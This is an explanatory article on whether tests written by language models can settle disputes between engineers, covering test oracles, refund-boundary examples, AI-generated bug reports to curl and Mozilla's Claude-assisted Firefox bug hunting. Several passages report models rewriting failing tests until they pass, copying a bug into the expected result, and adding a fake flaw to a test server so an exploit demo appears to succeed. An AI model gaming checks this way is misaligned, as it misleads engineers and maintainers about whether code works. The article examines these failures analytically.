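# When AI-Generated Tests Decide Disputes Between Engineers

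## Tests, expected results and specifications

A software test is a small program that runs other code on a chosen input and compares the outcome with an expected result. Engineers write tests to find faults and to notice when a later change breaks something that used to work. They also use tests when they disagree about whether some code is correct. One of them may write a test, and both then look at whether it passes. Engineers now often generate that test with a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text and can produce both prose and code.

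Research on the practice is recent. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) covers 130 papers on the subject, of which only four date from 2020 to 2022 and 14 from 2023. Public records of named engineers settling a dispute this way are even scarcer. Most are bug reports that reporters and maintainers (the people who look after a project) argued over, or proposed changes that somebody questioned before they were accepted.

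### The parts of a test

*Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in Google's book on software engineering, gives a minimal example. The test creates a calculator, has it subtract 5 from 2, and checks that the answer equals −3. The numbers 2 and 5 are the input, the call to the subtraction function is the execution, and −3 is the expected result, the outcome that the code should produce if the test is right. A computer can run the code and compare the results, but somebody who knows arithmetic had to supply the −3.

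The oracle is whatever supplies a test's expected result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject, traces the first use of the word to William Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a passage that the tester Michael Bolton quotes on DevelopSense, Howden later described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking a program's output, such as a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or an informal description of what the program should do. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle for a given program and input.

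An online shop shows the problem more clearly than subtraction does. On its policy page, the shop promises free delivery on "orders over 50 dollars", and it charges 5 dollars for delivery on smaller orders. An engineer writes the function that works out the charge. The engineer can easily run it on an order of exactly 50 dollars, but running it won't show whether a charge of zero is correct. Read literally, "over 50" excludes 50, but plenty of people would write the same words and mean to include it, and whoever wrote the page may never have considered the case.

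People write some programs to find an answer that nobody has yet. Barr and colleagues recall an older label for these programs, "non-testable". They also point out that, by the time of their survey, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but those advances did nothing to check the results.

Tests written by language models show the same imbalance. In a small preliminary study, *Nexus* (2025), which presents a system for generating expected results, had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from plain-language task descriptions and then sorted the incorrect tests by hand. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, 89% of the errors were in the expected result and 11% in the input. On five other benchmarks, 80 to 91% were in the expected result. The model is small and by now old, and the figures show only how its mistakes divided, not how many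 it made. Still, *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes much the same split. It finds that generating inputs that run is increasingly practical, while generating expected results that capture intended rather than observed behaviour remains a fundamental challenge.

Inputs are also a problem because there are too many to test. MIT's *Reading 2* (2025), from a course on software construction, gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers, where testing every pair would take 2⁶⁴ tests, about 18 billion billion. Every practical set of tests is therefore a sample, and software is hard to sample because it can work across a broad range of inputs and then fail at a single point. The division fault in Intel's Pentium chip affected roughly one division in 9 billion.

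### Where an expected result can come from

A specification is a statement, written or merely understood, of what the code should do. For a single function, MIT's definition covers which inputs are legal and how the returned value relates to them. It is the most obvious oracle, but there are others. For the order of exactly 50 dollars, an engineer could turn to any of these:

- A written specification. The policy page reads "over 50 dollars", so the engineer expects a charge of 5.
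- The person who asked for the feature. The shop's manager answers that 50 counts as free.
- An older version. Last year's checkout charged nothing on such orders, so the new one should charge nothing too.
- A second implementation. The shop's phone app works out delivery with separate code, and the engineer compares the two.
- A crash detector. The checkout must not crash on a 50-dollar order, whatever it charges.
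- The present code. The engineer runs the function, sees 0, and writes down 0 as the expected result.

The same charge can be correct according to one of these sources and a bug according to another. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies of language models that write or act as oracles. It sorts them in much the same way, but adds a source that older surveys had no category for, which is what the model learned in training. A model might treat free delivery at exactly 50 dollars as correct only because many shops in its training text work that way.

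Mughal and Bilal assess a verdict by what someone would cite to defend it. Reading a test doesn't reveal this, because two identical tests can have different sources, one the policy page and the other a guess. Just over half of the work they reviewed used no specification to reach its verdicts. Those methods therefore work on undocumented code, but they leave less to cite when somebody challenges the result. Mughal and Bilal add that their ordering of sources is conceptual, and that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-checked second implementation.

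Barr and colleagues make the possible errors precise. Imagine a perfect oracle G, the ground truth, which gives the right answer in every case. Nobody has G, but it serves as a yardstick for a real oracle D. For any observed behaviour *a*:

- D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), meaning that whatever D accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), meaning that D accepts everything that is correct.

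An oracle that accepts any delivery charge between 0 and 5 dollars is complete but unsound, because it never rejects a right answer but accepts many wrong ones. An oracle that requires the text "0.00" and rejects "0" is incomplete if the shop accepts either. Real oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. They are also partial, meaning they give no answer for some inputs. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls oracles heuristic devices for this sort of reason, since they are useful in making decisions but sometimes point to the wrong one.

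### Crashes, and everything else

Hardly any engineer needs a specification to decide that a program is broken when it crashes or writes into memory it should not touch. A sign of failure that everyone accepts in this way is called an implicit oracle. It works on nearly any program, so it suits fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program large amounts of random input and watches for failures. Barr and colleagues note exceptions, such as a system whose purpose is to find crashes, where a crash can be acceptable or even desired.

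Most disagreements lie outside this class. A checkout that charges 5 dollars on a 50-dollar order returns an ordinary number without crashing, and whether that number is wrong depends on a rule that exists partly on a policy page and partly in people's heads. This is normal for software. Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners often write no specifications, and that the ones they do write quickly go out of date. Ordinary documentation is more common, but it tends to be incomplete and ambiguous.

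A tester can sometimes catch a fault without knowing the exact result to expect. Bolton's example is the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so a tester who doesn't know the cosine of 72 can still reject an answer of 4.2. A tester can also check two runs against each other. Since eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1, a program that computes powers of e should return two numbers for 0.3 and −0.3 whose product is 1, apart from rounding, and the tester doesn't need to know either number. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. In the shop, adding an item to a basket should never raise the delivery charge. Checking that rule would expose some mistakes, but it wouldn't settle the question about exactly 50 dollars.

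### Changes, reviews and the grading of tests

Engineers mostly encounter tests when somebody wants to change shared code. That person usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that other people review before it enters the codebase. *About pull requests*, a help page on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, describes the stages. The author works on a separate copy and opens the request, colleagues comment on particular lines, automated checks run, the author revises, and somebody merges the result. The reading and commenting is called code review. Google requires it for almost every change, however small, and another engineer has to agree that the code does what its author claims.

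Regression tests are automated checks that a project keeps to detect when later changes alter existing behaviour. Their expected results usually come from what the program did before. Barr and colleagues write that regression testing assumes the previous version can serve as an oracle for existing behaviour. This assumption suits changes that should leave behaviour alone. If the requirements have changed, the old and new expected results differ for at least one input, and somebody has to update the test.

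How would anyone know whether a set of tests is any good? One common measure is coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. If a program has 100 lines and the tests run 90 of them, coverage is 90%. Bender warns that the figure records only that a line ran, and nothing about what came of it. The delivery function shows the gap:

```
def delivery(total):
    if total >= 50: return 0
    return 5
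```

Suppose the shop has two tests. One checks that delivery is free for a 60-dollar order, and the other checks that it costs 5 dollars for a 20-dollar order. Together they run every line, so coverage is 100%. If someone changes `>=` to `>`, the function charges for delivery on orders of exactly 50 dollars, but both tests still pass.

Mutation testing means planting small faults like this one to check whether the tests detect them. A tool makes many such edits, one at a time, reruns the tests on each altered copy, and reports what share of the planted faults made at least one test fail. Here the undetected fault reveals a missing test at exactly 50 dollars. Somebody still has to decide what result that test should expect. If the shop meant "over 50" literally, the version with `>` is correct, and the planted edit fixed an error in the original code.

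### How a language model writes a test

A model starts from its prompt, the material that a person or program gives it. For a test, this may include the code, the proposed change, the text of a bug report (an "issue") or a statement of requirements. Ma and Nasir U. (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave models only the business requirements, with no code or sample outputs. The prompt limits which oracles the model can use. A model given only the delivery function has to work out the shop's intentions from the code, or from what it knows about shops in general.

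*Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes two kinds of check: assertions, which typically compare a value with an expected one, and exceptional oracles, which check that the code reports an error. For example, a delivery function might reasonably report an error when an order total is minus 20 dollars, and a test can check that it does.

Then the test has to run. Suppose the shop uses the version with `>`, and a customer files a bug report about paying for delivery on a 50-dollar order. The model reads the report and the function, and writes a test that expects a charge of 0. The first run may well fail for reasons unrelated to the delivery charge, such as a misspelt function name or a missing file. The surrounding program returns the error message to the model, the model corrects the test, and the program runs it again. This time the test fails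 because the function returns 5 instead of the expected 0.

That message could result from a fault in the code or in the test. The model can leave the test failing to demonstrate the bug, edit the function, or change the expected result to 5. A model that revises its test until it passes may write the bug into the test. An agent (a language model that can read files, run programs and edit code over many steps) can repeat this process many times before a person looks at anything.

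### Why engineers reach for a test in an argument

Part of the answer is that tests save effort. Bender notes that once a check exists as code, a company can run it thousands of times a day, and that a reviewer who sees a passing test for each case doesn't have to tediously trace those cases through the code by hand. Writing the test used to take the most effort, but a model can now draft one from a short request.

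In 2005, the team behind Google's search server was struggling. At one point, it had to roll back more than 80% of its releases because of bugs that affected users. The team's technical lead began requiring tests with every change. Within a year, according to Bender, emergency releases had halved, even though the team was making more changes than ever.

A test should also be repeatable, so that two engineers who remember a failure differently can both run the same file. Google doesn't allow its smallest tests to use the network or the disk, or to pause to wait for something, because each of these can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next.

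A test also seems impersonal. Code review can be uncomfortable because, according to Google's account of it, people are proud of their work and reluctant to open it to criticism. Reviewers at Google are not supposed to propose alternatives out of personal opinion. Google's guide for reviewers, which *Entries for September 2025* (2025) reproduces, states that "technical facts and data overrule opinions and personal preferences". A failing test looks like such a fact, and it can look even more neutral if a model wrote it rather than either party to the dispute.

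## What a test must do to settle a disagreement

Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds "within 30 days". Engineer A writes the function that checks whether a customer is still in time, where `days` is the number of days since delivery:

```
def refund_allowed(days):
    return days < 30
```

Engineer B objects that a customer who comes back on day 30 is still within 30 days, so the comparison should be `<=`. They agree to let a test decide. A shows the function to a language model, which writes a test checking that the function refuses a refund on day 30, and the test passes. B shows another model only the policy, and that model writes a test checking that the function grants the refund, which fails.

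```
assert refund_allowed(30) == False   # from A's code: passes
assert refund_allowed(30) == True    # from the policy: fails
```

A now has a passing test and B has a failing one, but the tests haven't settled their disagreement. Both tests ran the same function on the same input, and both times it refused the refund, which A and B had never disputed.

### The argument from a passing test

A's argument is that the test passed, so A is right. It needs at least four premises:

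1. The test exercises the behaviour in dispute.
2. Both sides accept its expected result.
3. It would have come out differently if B had been right.
4. Its expected result did not come from A's code.

A's test does run the function on day 30, so it meets the first condition. It meets none of the others.

Even the first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because tests can reach full coverage and still miss the boundary, as they did with the delivery charge. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, looked for such gaps in 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. The tests nearly always covered the values of true-or-false inputs (above 93% on average), but they covered negative numbers in only 23.8% of the cases where those were relevant, and empty inputs in 38.8%. The models did much better on boundaries they could infer directly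 from the code. A model would therefore probably test day 30 here, because 30 appears in the function, but it could easily miss a limit that appears only in the policy.

Sometimes a test doesn't check what its name describes. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, describes a generated test that never ran the race condition it was supposed to recreate. A race condition is a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first.

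Two engineers can agree on the expected result and still disagree about whether the code produces it. In the refund case, agreeing on the result leaves nothing to argue about. Once A and B agree on what should happen on day 30, they can tell from the `<` sign whether the code does it, and running the test is a formality. But most code is longer than one line, so engineers who agree that an invoice should come to 118.40 may still need a test to find out whether the program produces that figure.

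Tests also contain requirements that nobody agreed to. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives models real bug reports from open-source projects and grades their fixes with tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions, which comes to at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of a successor benchmark, suggests why. Developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so even tests that no model wrote can require details that another correct solution wouldn't share.

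A's test would have passed even if B had been right about the policy. If the shop had always meant to include day 30, A's function would still read `days < 30`, and the model would still have copied that boundary into the test. The test does fail if someone replaces `<` with `<=`, so it can tell the two versions of the code apart. But a test can detect every change in the code without showing whether the code is right.

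That happened because the model took its answer from A's function. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports the same behaviour in an experiment, where the model was worse at recognising correct assertions when the code it was given was buggy. When asked to justify one verdict, the model generated the explanation that a method "is expected to return -2", a value taken from the implementation.

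This last premise holds even though code is often the best surviving record of what its programmers wanted. A needed evidence that the present behaviour is right, and a test that copies that behaviour can't provide it. Such a test is still worth keeping, because it will signal a later change.

Hiding the code from the model doesn't guarantee independence either. madewithlove, a software company, gives the example of an agent that misunderstands a rule about late fees. The business charges €12 after 14 days. The agent's code charges after 30 days, and its test expects a fee of 25 on day 31. The test passes because it and the code came from the same misunderstanding.

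### Who can decide about day 30

B's test, unlike A's, started from the policy, but it doesn't settle what "within 30 days" means, because the model had to pick a reading and happened to pick B's. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, had GPT-5 write test cases from plain-language requirements. Fourteen of them disagreed with the reference answer, and nine of those came from a single rule, "A professor cannot teach colleagues". The model took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, as many of the researchers' own students had. Cunha and Macedo's evidence, which they call anecdotal, suggests that the model struggles with requirements that people also find ambiguous.

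Legislators have also had to set this boundary, and they have chosen differently. The UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* gives buyers 30 days to reject goods that fall short of the legal standards, starting the day after delivery (or later, if the buyer gets ownership later or the trader still has to install something). Ireland's *Consumer Rights Act 2022* gives a similar right, but its 30 days ordinarily begin "with" the relevant time itself. If goods arrive on 1 March and nothing else delays the start, the British buyer has until the end of 31 March, which is day 30 by the shop's count, while the Irish buyer has until the end of 30 March, which is day 29. A's `days < 30` would therefore be correct in Ireland but a bug in Britain.

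Ireland's *Interpretation Act 2005* includes the first day in any period "reckoned from a particular day". Northern Ireland's equivalent, *Construction of Enactments*, uses nearly the same words but excludes it. These laws show that ordinary English doesn't settle whether the first day counts, though they don't govern a shop's voluntary refund policy. In *Michael Hickey*, an Irish insolvency case, a 14-day limit ran out on either 22 or 23 September 2016, depending on whether the day of a creditors' meeting counted.

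The person to ask about the refund policy is whoever has authority over it. Lahiri (2026) makes the general point in *Intent Formalization* that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". If the shop's manager says that day 30 counts, B's test settles the matter and A's code is wrong. The test hasn't changed since it first failed, but both engineers now have reason to accept its expected result. If the manager says that day 30 doesn't count, A's test is the one to keep.

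A model can help to get that answer. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs on which they behave differently, and shows the user tests based on those inputs. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", one test has the lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2]. The user rejects it, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Used like this, a generated test is a question for somebody who knows the answer. For the shop, the question would be "A customer returns an item on day 30. Refund or not?", and the manager could answer it without reading any code.

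### What the code does, what it should do, and whether it matters

Tests are much better at settling disputes about what the code does than disputes about what it should do, like the one between A and B. Suppose B had claimed that the finished checkout accepts day 30 after all, because another part of the program rounds the number of days down. The engineers could find out by running the whole checkout, as long as they used the version and conditions in dispute. They wouldn't need a policy, and it wouldn't matter where the expected result came from, because it would only be a prediction.

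Differential testing runs several implementations of one specification on the same input. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) reasons that when the outputs differ, at least one implementation must contain a bug. The comparison doesn't identify which one, and the reasoning assumes that the specification permits only one answer, when sometimes it permits several. *CornerCase* (2026), a system that compares implementations of network protocols, finds differences where several behaviours are arguably acceptable. It uses a language model to score each difference from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be a real bug. Running the programs can therefore show that they differ, but deciding whether the difference is a bug requires a judgement about the specification.

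To settle a dispute about what the code should do, a test needs an expected result that both sides accept. Sometimes they can agree on one without a specification, for example that the code should not crash, but usually they have to get it from a document or a person.

Engineers can also disagree about whether the difference matters. Suppose the manager has ruled that day 30 counts, and A replies that perhaps three customers a year return something on day 30, and the staff refund them anyway. B wants a fix before the next release. Both accept the test and agree that it fails, so another test wouldn't settle the dispute. The team could adopt a rule that any wrongly refused refund blocks a release, and a test could then check for one, but somebody would still have to choose that rule.

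Maintainers may reject many changes that pass the tests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. METR made this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

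Some of the rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests didn't check. Others were for code that didn't fix the problem or that broke something else. A better test could have settled those disputes, so the gap isn't entirely a matter of taste. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so newer ones may do better. Still, a maintainer who rejects a change after its tests pass isn't necessarily contradicting the tests.

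### Four verdicts on a test

So far the question has been what a test reveals about the code. One can also ask what the code reveals about the test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the University of Luxembourg, classifies each test by running it on a faulty version of some code and on the correct version. Two runs with two possible results give four outcomes:

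| Verdict on the test | Faulty code | Correct code | Its value in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | Supports the engineer who is right |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | Supports the engineer who is wrong |
| Non-discriminating | Passes | Passes | None, though it looks like support for whoever wrote the code |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | None, though it looks like a bug in the code |

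The researchers could fill in both columns because they had planted the faults themselves. They found that fault-enforcing tests were several times as common as fault-revealing ones.

A and B don't have that advantage. If day 30 counts, A's function is faulty, A's test is fault-enforcing, and B's test is fault-revealing. If day 30 doesn't count, the labels swap. Nobody can label the tests without first knowing which version is correct, which is what A and B disagree about.

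The engineers can still run each test on both versions, A's with `<` and B's with `<=`, without knowing who is right. A test that gives the same result on both can't help them choose. They can discard a test for day 10, because both versions allow the refund. Each of the two day-30 tests passes on one version and fails on the other, so the engineers can take those to the manager.

Many test-writing tools run each new test only on the present code, and repair or discard it if it fails. If that code is faulty, this removes every fault-revealing test along with the invalid ones. The remaining tests all pass, but they are either fault-enforcing or non-discriminating.

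### How far a pass should change anyone's mind

Most real tests are neither perfect nor worthless, and Bayes' rule gives a way to measure what a pass is worth. In its odds form:

```
odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | code correct) / P(pass | code faulty)
```

The fraction compares how often the test passes on correct code with how often it passes on faulty code. Two invented tests can illustrate this, assuming the engineers start out believing there is a 50% chance that the code is correct.

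Suppose two tests show the same green tick when they pass. Both pass 95% of the time on correct code, but the first also passes 80% of the time on faulty code, while the second does so only 10% of the time. If the code has a 50% chance of being correct beforehand, a pass on the first test multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises that chance to about 54%. A pass on the second test multiplies the odds by 9.5 and raises the chance to about 90%.

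The poorer test is more informative when it fails. It fails on 5% of correct code and 20% of faulty code, so a failure cuts the odds that the code is correct from even to one to four, or a 20% chance. If ten tests like it all passed, the chance would rise from 50% to about 85%, but only if their mistakes were independent.

A's test is worse than either. The model copied the expected result from the function, so the test would pass whether or not the function was right. The probability of a pass is 100% in both cases, so the fraction is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

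This arithmetic depends on pass rates that nobody knows exactly for a generated test. *CVeDRL* (2026) calculates how reliable a test must be before a pass counts in the code's favour at all. In its simplified model, the probability that the test's assertion is valid must exceed 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the average coverage. That threshold is 50% at full coverage and 62.5% at 60% coverage.

Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, a system that generates programs and tests together, go further and keep a running estimate of whether each test is itself valid. Call that probability *b*. A pass then multiplies the odds that the code is correct by

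```
(b + α(1 − b)) / (βb + γ(1 − b))
```

Here α is the chance that correct code passes a broken test, β the chance that faulty code passes a valid test, and γ the chance that faulty code passes a broken test. With invented values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, passing a test known to be valid raises the probability that the code is correct from 50% to about 83%. If the test has only a 50% chance of being valid, a pass raises it to about 69%. If γ is instead 0.9, as might happen when broken tests tend to copy faulty code, the fraction falls to exactly 1. Correct and faulty code are then equally likely to pass, so a pass is no evidence that the code is correct.

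Treating generated tests as unreliable seems to work better than either trusting them or not using them. In Silva and Perera's experiments, AgentCoder, an earlier system that assumes its generated tests are correct, did worse with one model than simply asking that model for the program. BACE beat CodeSIM, which doesn't use generated tests, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. BACE also uses the one to three worked examples in each problem statement. It assumes throughout that these are correct, because otherwise the programs and the tests could converge on the same mistake. A and B have no worked example for day 30 until the manager gives them one.

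## Disputes over whether a bug is real

Daniel Stenberg founded and leads curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. From 2019, the project paid for reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit. For years, more than 15% of the reports were correct. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He blames "AI slop", the common name for worthless machine-written submissions, and also weaker reports from people who were presumably misled by AI too, though less obviously.

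Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines an AI-generated vulnerability report that looked like the record of a test, though nobody had run one. The function named as the source of the bug did not exist, the debugger session and register contents were fictitious, and the crash did not happen.

A model can generate such a report in moments, but somebody on the curl team has to look for the function and try to cause the crash. If that takes three hours and 15% of reports are real, the team spends 20 hours for each real vulnerability. At 5%, it spends 60. Stenberg also quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

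According to LWN, a news site for Linux and open-source developers, Stenberg first tried to screen people reporting bugs to the curl project by adding a form that asked whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. He also tried bans, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

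Questioning the reporter doesn't always work either. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, says in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that many reporters now lack the knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. He estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once.

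### Arguing with a chatbot through a person

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows, uses the term "Promptsplainer" for a contributor who submits a chatbot's confident explanation or sprawling patch (de Icaza, 2026, *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*). When a maintainer points out a flaw, the Promptsplainer pastes the comment into the chat and sends back whatever it produces. The maintainer is then arguing with a model through someone who can't judge either side, and each round adds more text but no new evidence about the code.

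De Icaza doesn't want projects to ban the tools. About 80% of the pull requests that SwiftTerm receives involve AI, and over the past year they have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. De Icaza runs two AI reviewers on each one before reading it closely, and they regularly find real design flaws. De Icaza objects that rules on how people write code also block good work. The Godot game engine project rejected a small fix that de Icaza's team had already tested in production, because de Icaza had disclosed using AI.

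Most contributors don't argue when maintainers reject their pull requests as AI slop. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular code repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop and found 1,786 in 76 repositories, mostly from 2026. Projects merged 11 of them, and a typical rejection took about six hours. The contributor protested in only 4.1% of cases.

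In 439 cases, the maintainer gave no reason. Maintainers said 67 times that the author hadn't shown that anyone had verified the change, and 64 times that the change didn't fix the underlying problem. In another 117 cases, they said only that the change looked AI-generated. One project has a bot that closes any pull request whose description lacks proof of testing. These counts are rough evidence about AI contributions in general, because two repositories supplied about 42% of the sample and the study could find only what somebody had labelled. Some of the work may also have come from inexperienced people working without AI.

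### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also had reasons to be wary of AI-assisted bug reports. Its *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes their record as mixed and adds that "skepticism is earned". The reports that changed Mozilla's mind came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a hard test that Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4.6. The model could reproduce many old Firefox vulnerabilities, but it might have seen them in training, so the researchers asked it to find new ones in the current version. After twenty minutes, it reported a use-after-free, a fault in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. One researcher confirmed the fault on a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox, then two colleagues did too. The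 researchers filed a report, with a description and a proposed patch, only after these checks. Meanwhile, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

A Mozilla researcher then encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, even when nobody was sure that a crash mattered for security. curl had wanted the opposite from its reporters. Mozilla could handle this because the reports came with minimal test cases, small inputs that its engineers could run themselves. According to Ben Asher and colleagues, Firefox's engineers said that detailed demonstrations and candidate patches also helped them trust the reports.

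Anthropic sent 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and rated 14 of the bugs as high severity. It also counted 90 other bugs, many of them less serious. Its engineers began merging fixes within hours of the first reports.

Mozilla then built its own pipeline, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but they raised too many false alarms. In the new pipeline, an agent must write and run a test case for each suspected bug, and it drops any bug it can't reproduce. The rest of the pipeline removes duplicates and passes the findings to engineers.

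The basic instruction tells the model that a certain piece of code has a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. This would be a terrible way to ask for an opinion, because it encourages the model to invent a bug. It does much less harm when the model also has to trigger the bug.

With Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, the pipeline found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's April 2026 releases fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. By this point Mozilla was both reporting the bugs and maintaining the code. The 112 earlier reports are better evidence about disputes because they came from outsiders, who had to convince engineers who expected false alarms.

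### Why a crash could settle it

The model chose the input and wrote the test, but the expected result came from an implicit oracle, since everyone involved already accepted that Firefox shouldn't corrupt its own memory. Mozilla detects such faults with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and reports when the program touches memory it shouldn't. These reports don't depend on the model's interpretation of the code. If that interpretation is wrong, the test case runs and AddressSanitizer reports nothing. In the refund example, by contrast, the model copied the mistake into the expected result, and the test passed.

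The maintainer also doesn't have to trust the reporter or find out whether the reporter understands the bug, because a crash that reproduces is real even if a Promptsplainer reported it.

A reproduction can help distinguish real bug reports from false ones. Suppose, for example, that 5% of reports are real, and that a reproduction works for 80% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. A report then has about an 81% chance of being real if its reproduction works, and about a 1% chance if it doesn't.

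Discarding everything in the second group would still lose a fifth of the real bugs. Mozilla can accept that loss in a pipeline that generates its own leads and can search the same code again with a better model. A maintainer should be more careful about discarding a person's report, because some faults appear only on unusual hardware or when two operations happen to finish in the wrong order.

Mozilla had also decided in advance how to rate the bugs it found. A use-after-free or an out-of-bounds memory access normally counts as high severity if ordinary browsing can trigger it, and as moderate if the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps. Bugs that are merely annoying, such as a safe crash, are rated low. Mozilla generally assumes that an attacker could exploit a bug with enough effort, and spends its time finding and fixing more bugs instead of checking whether each one is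 exploitable.

This rule leaves much less to argue about, but it probably rates some harmless bugs as high. Mozilla acknowledges that a high rating doesn't mean an attack is practical, since Firefox has several layers of defence and one bug is rarely enough to get through them. For a browser with hundreds of millions of users, overrating a few bugs seems better than dismissing a dangerous one.

A crash detector couldn't have settled every case, though. Mozilla published twelve of the reports, and one depended on whether a privileged part of the browser should accept images from a less trusted part. Mozilla notes that this took "difficult-to-automate reasoning" about which inputs to trust.

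### When the demonstration proves too little

A test often needs scaffolding, extra code that stands in for a user, a network or another machine. If a fault in the scaffolding causes the test to fail, the failure shows nothing about the program.

A serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, became public in October 2026. Hours later, Taylor (2026) reported in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that the demonstrations people were posting didn't work on an ordinary PHP server. In some, the language model had added a separate severe flaw to the test server, and the demonstration then displayed a success message.

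Taylor never doubted that PHP had a bug, and the post's claim that no working attack existed soon went out of date. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A bad demonstration can therefore be ignored, but it isn't evidence that the code is safe. The claims in this case were also public, and concerned a flaw that PHP's maintainers already accepted. There doesn't seem to be a clear recorded example of the same failure in a report to a maintainer who doubted the bug.

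Mozilla limits what a reproduction may change rather than banning scaffolding, because some good tests need it. One of Mozilla's published test cases simulates a person choosing a colour, which an automated test can't otherwise do, and another simulates a malicious server. Some reports concern what an attacker could do after taking over the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs each web page's code. For those reports, the model may modify Firefox's source code, but only code that runs inside the sandbox. The attacker would already control that code, so the changes give the attacker no extra power. A maintainer can read the changes to check that they stay inside the sandbox.

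A test can also run the real program under conditions that no user would meet. Most of the PHP demonstrations that Taylor examined needed a server that already had another serious flaw. Ben Asher and colleagues report a milder case from their own work. They asked Claude to turn the Firefox bugs into working attacks, and it succeeded with two in several hundred attempts. They state plainly that these attacks worked only in a test environment from which they had removed the sandbox and other protections. The bugs were real, but the attacks would have failed against a normal copy of Firefox.

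Maintainers see a simpler version of this in pull requests. Raskin and colleagues describe a pull request that fixed a problem which could not occur in practice. The contributor had believed a false alarm from a static analysis tool, which reads code without running it.

*Security scanning at Foundation scale* (Apache Software Foundation, 2026) describes an attempt to settle which conditions are realistic before any bug is reported. The foundation looks after hundreds of open-source projects and scanned 230 of their repositories with Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026. Its security team first did threat modelling with the projects, which means working out which attackers and situations the software should withstand. If a finding depends on some other situation, it can then be checked against a decision the project has already made.

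### Real bugs, disputed vulnerabilities

By spring 2026 the fabricated reports to curl had mostly stopped. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15 to 16%, and many more of the other reports described a real bug. Nearly every report now used AI. The workload still grew because there were far more reports, and by a later post, *The pressure*, the project was getting more than one a day. Better reports also take longer to assess. In the October slides, Stenberg rates AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context.

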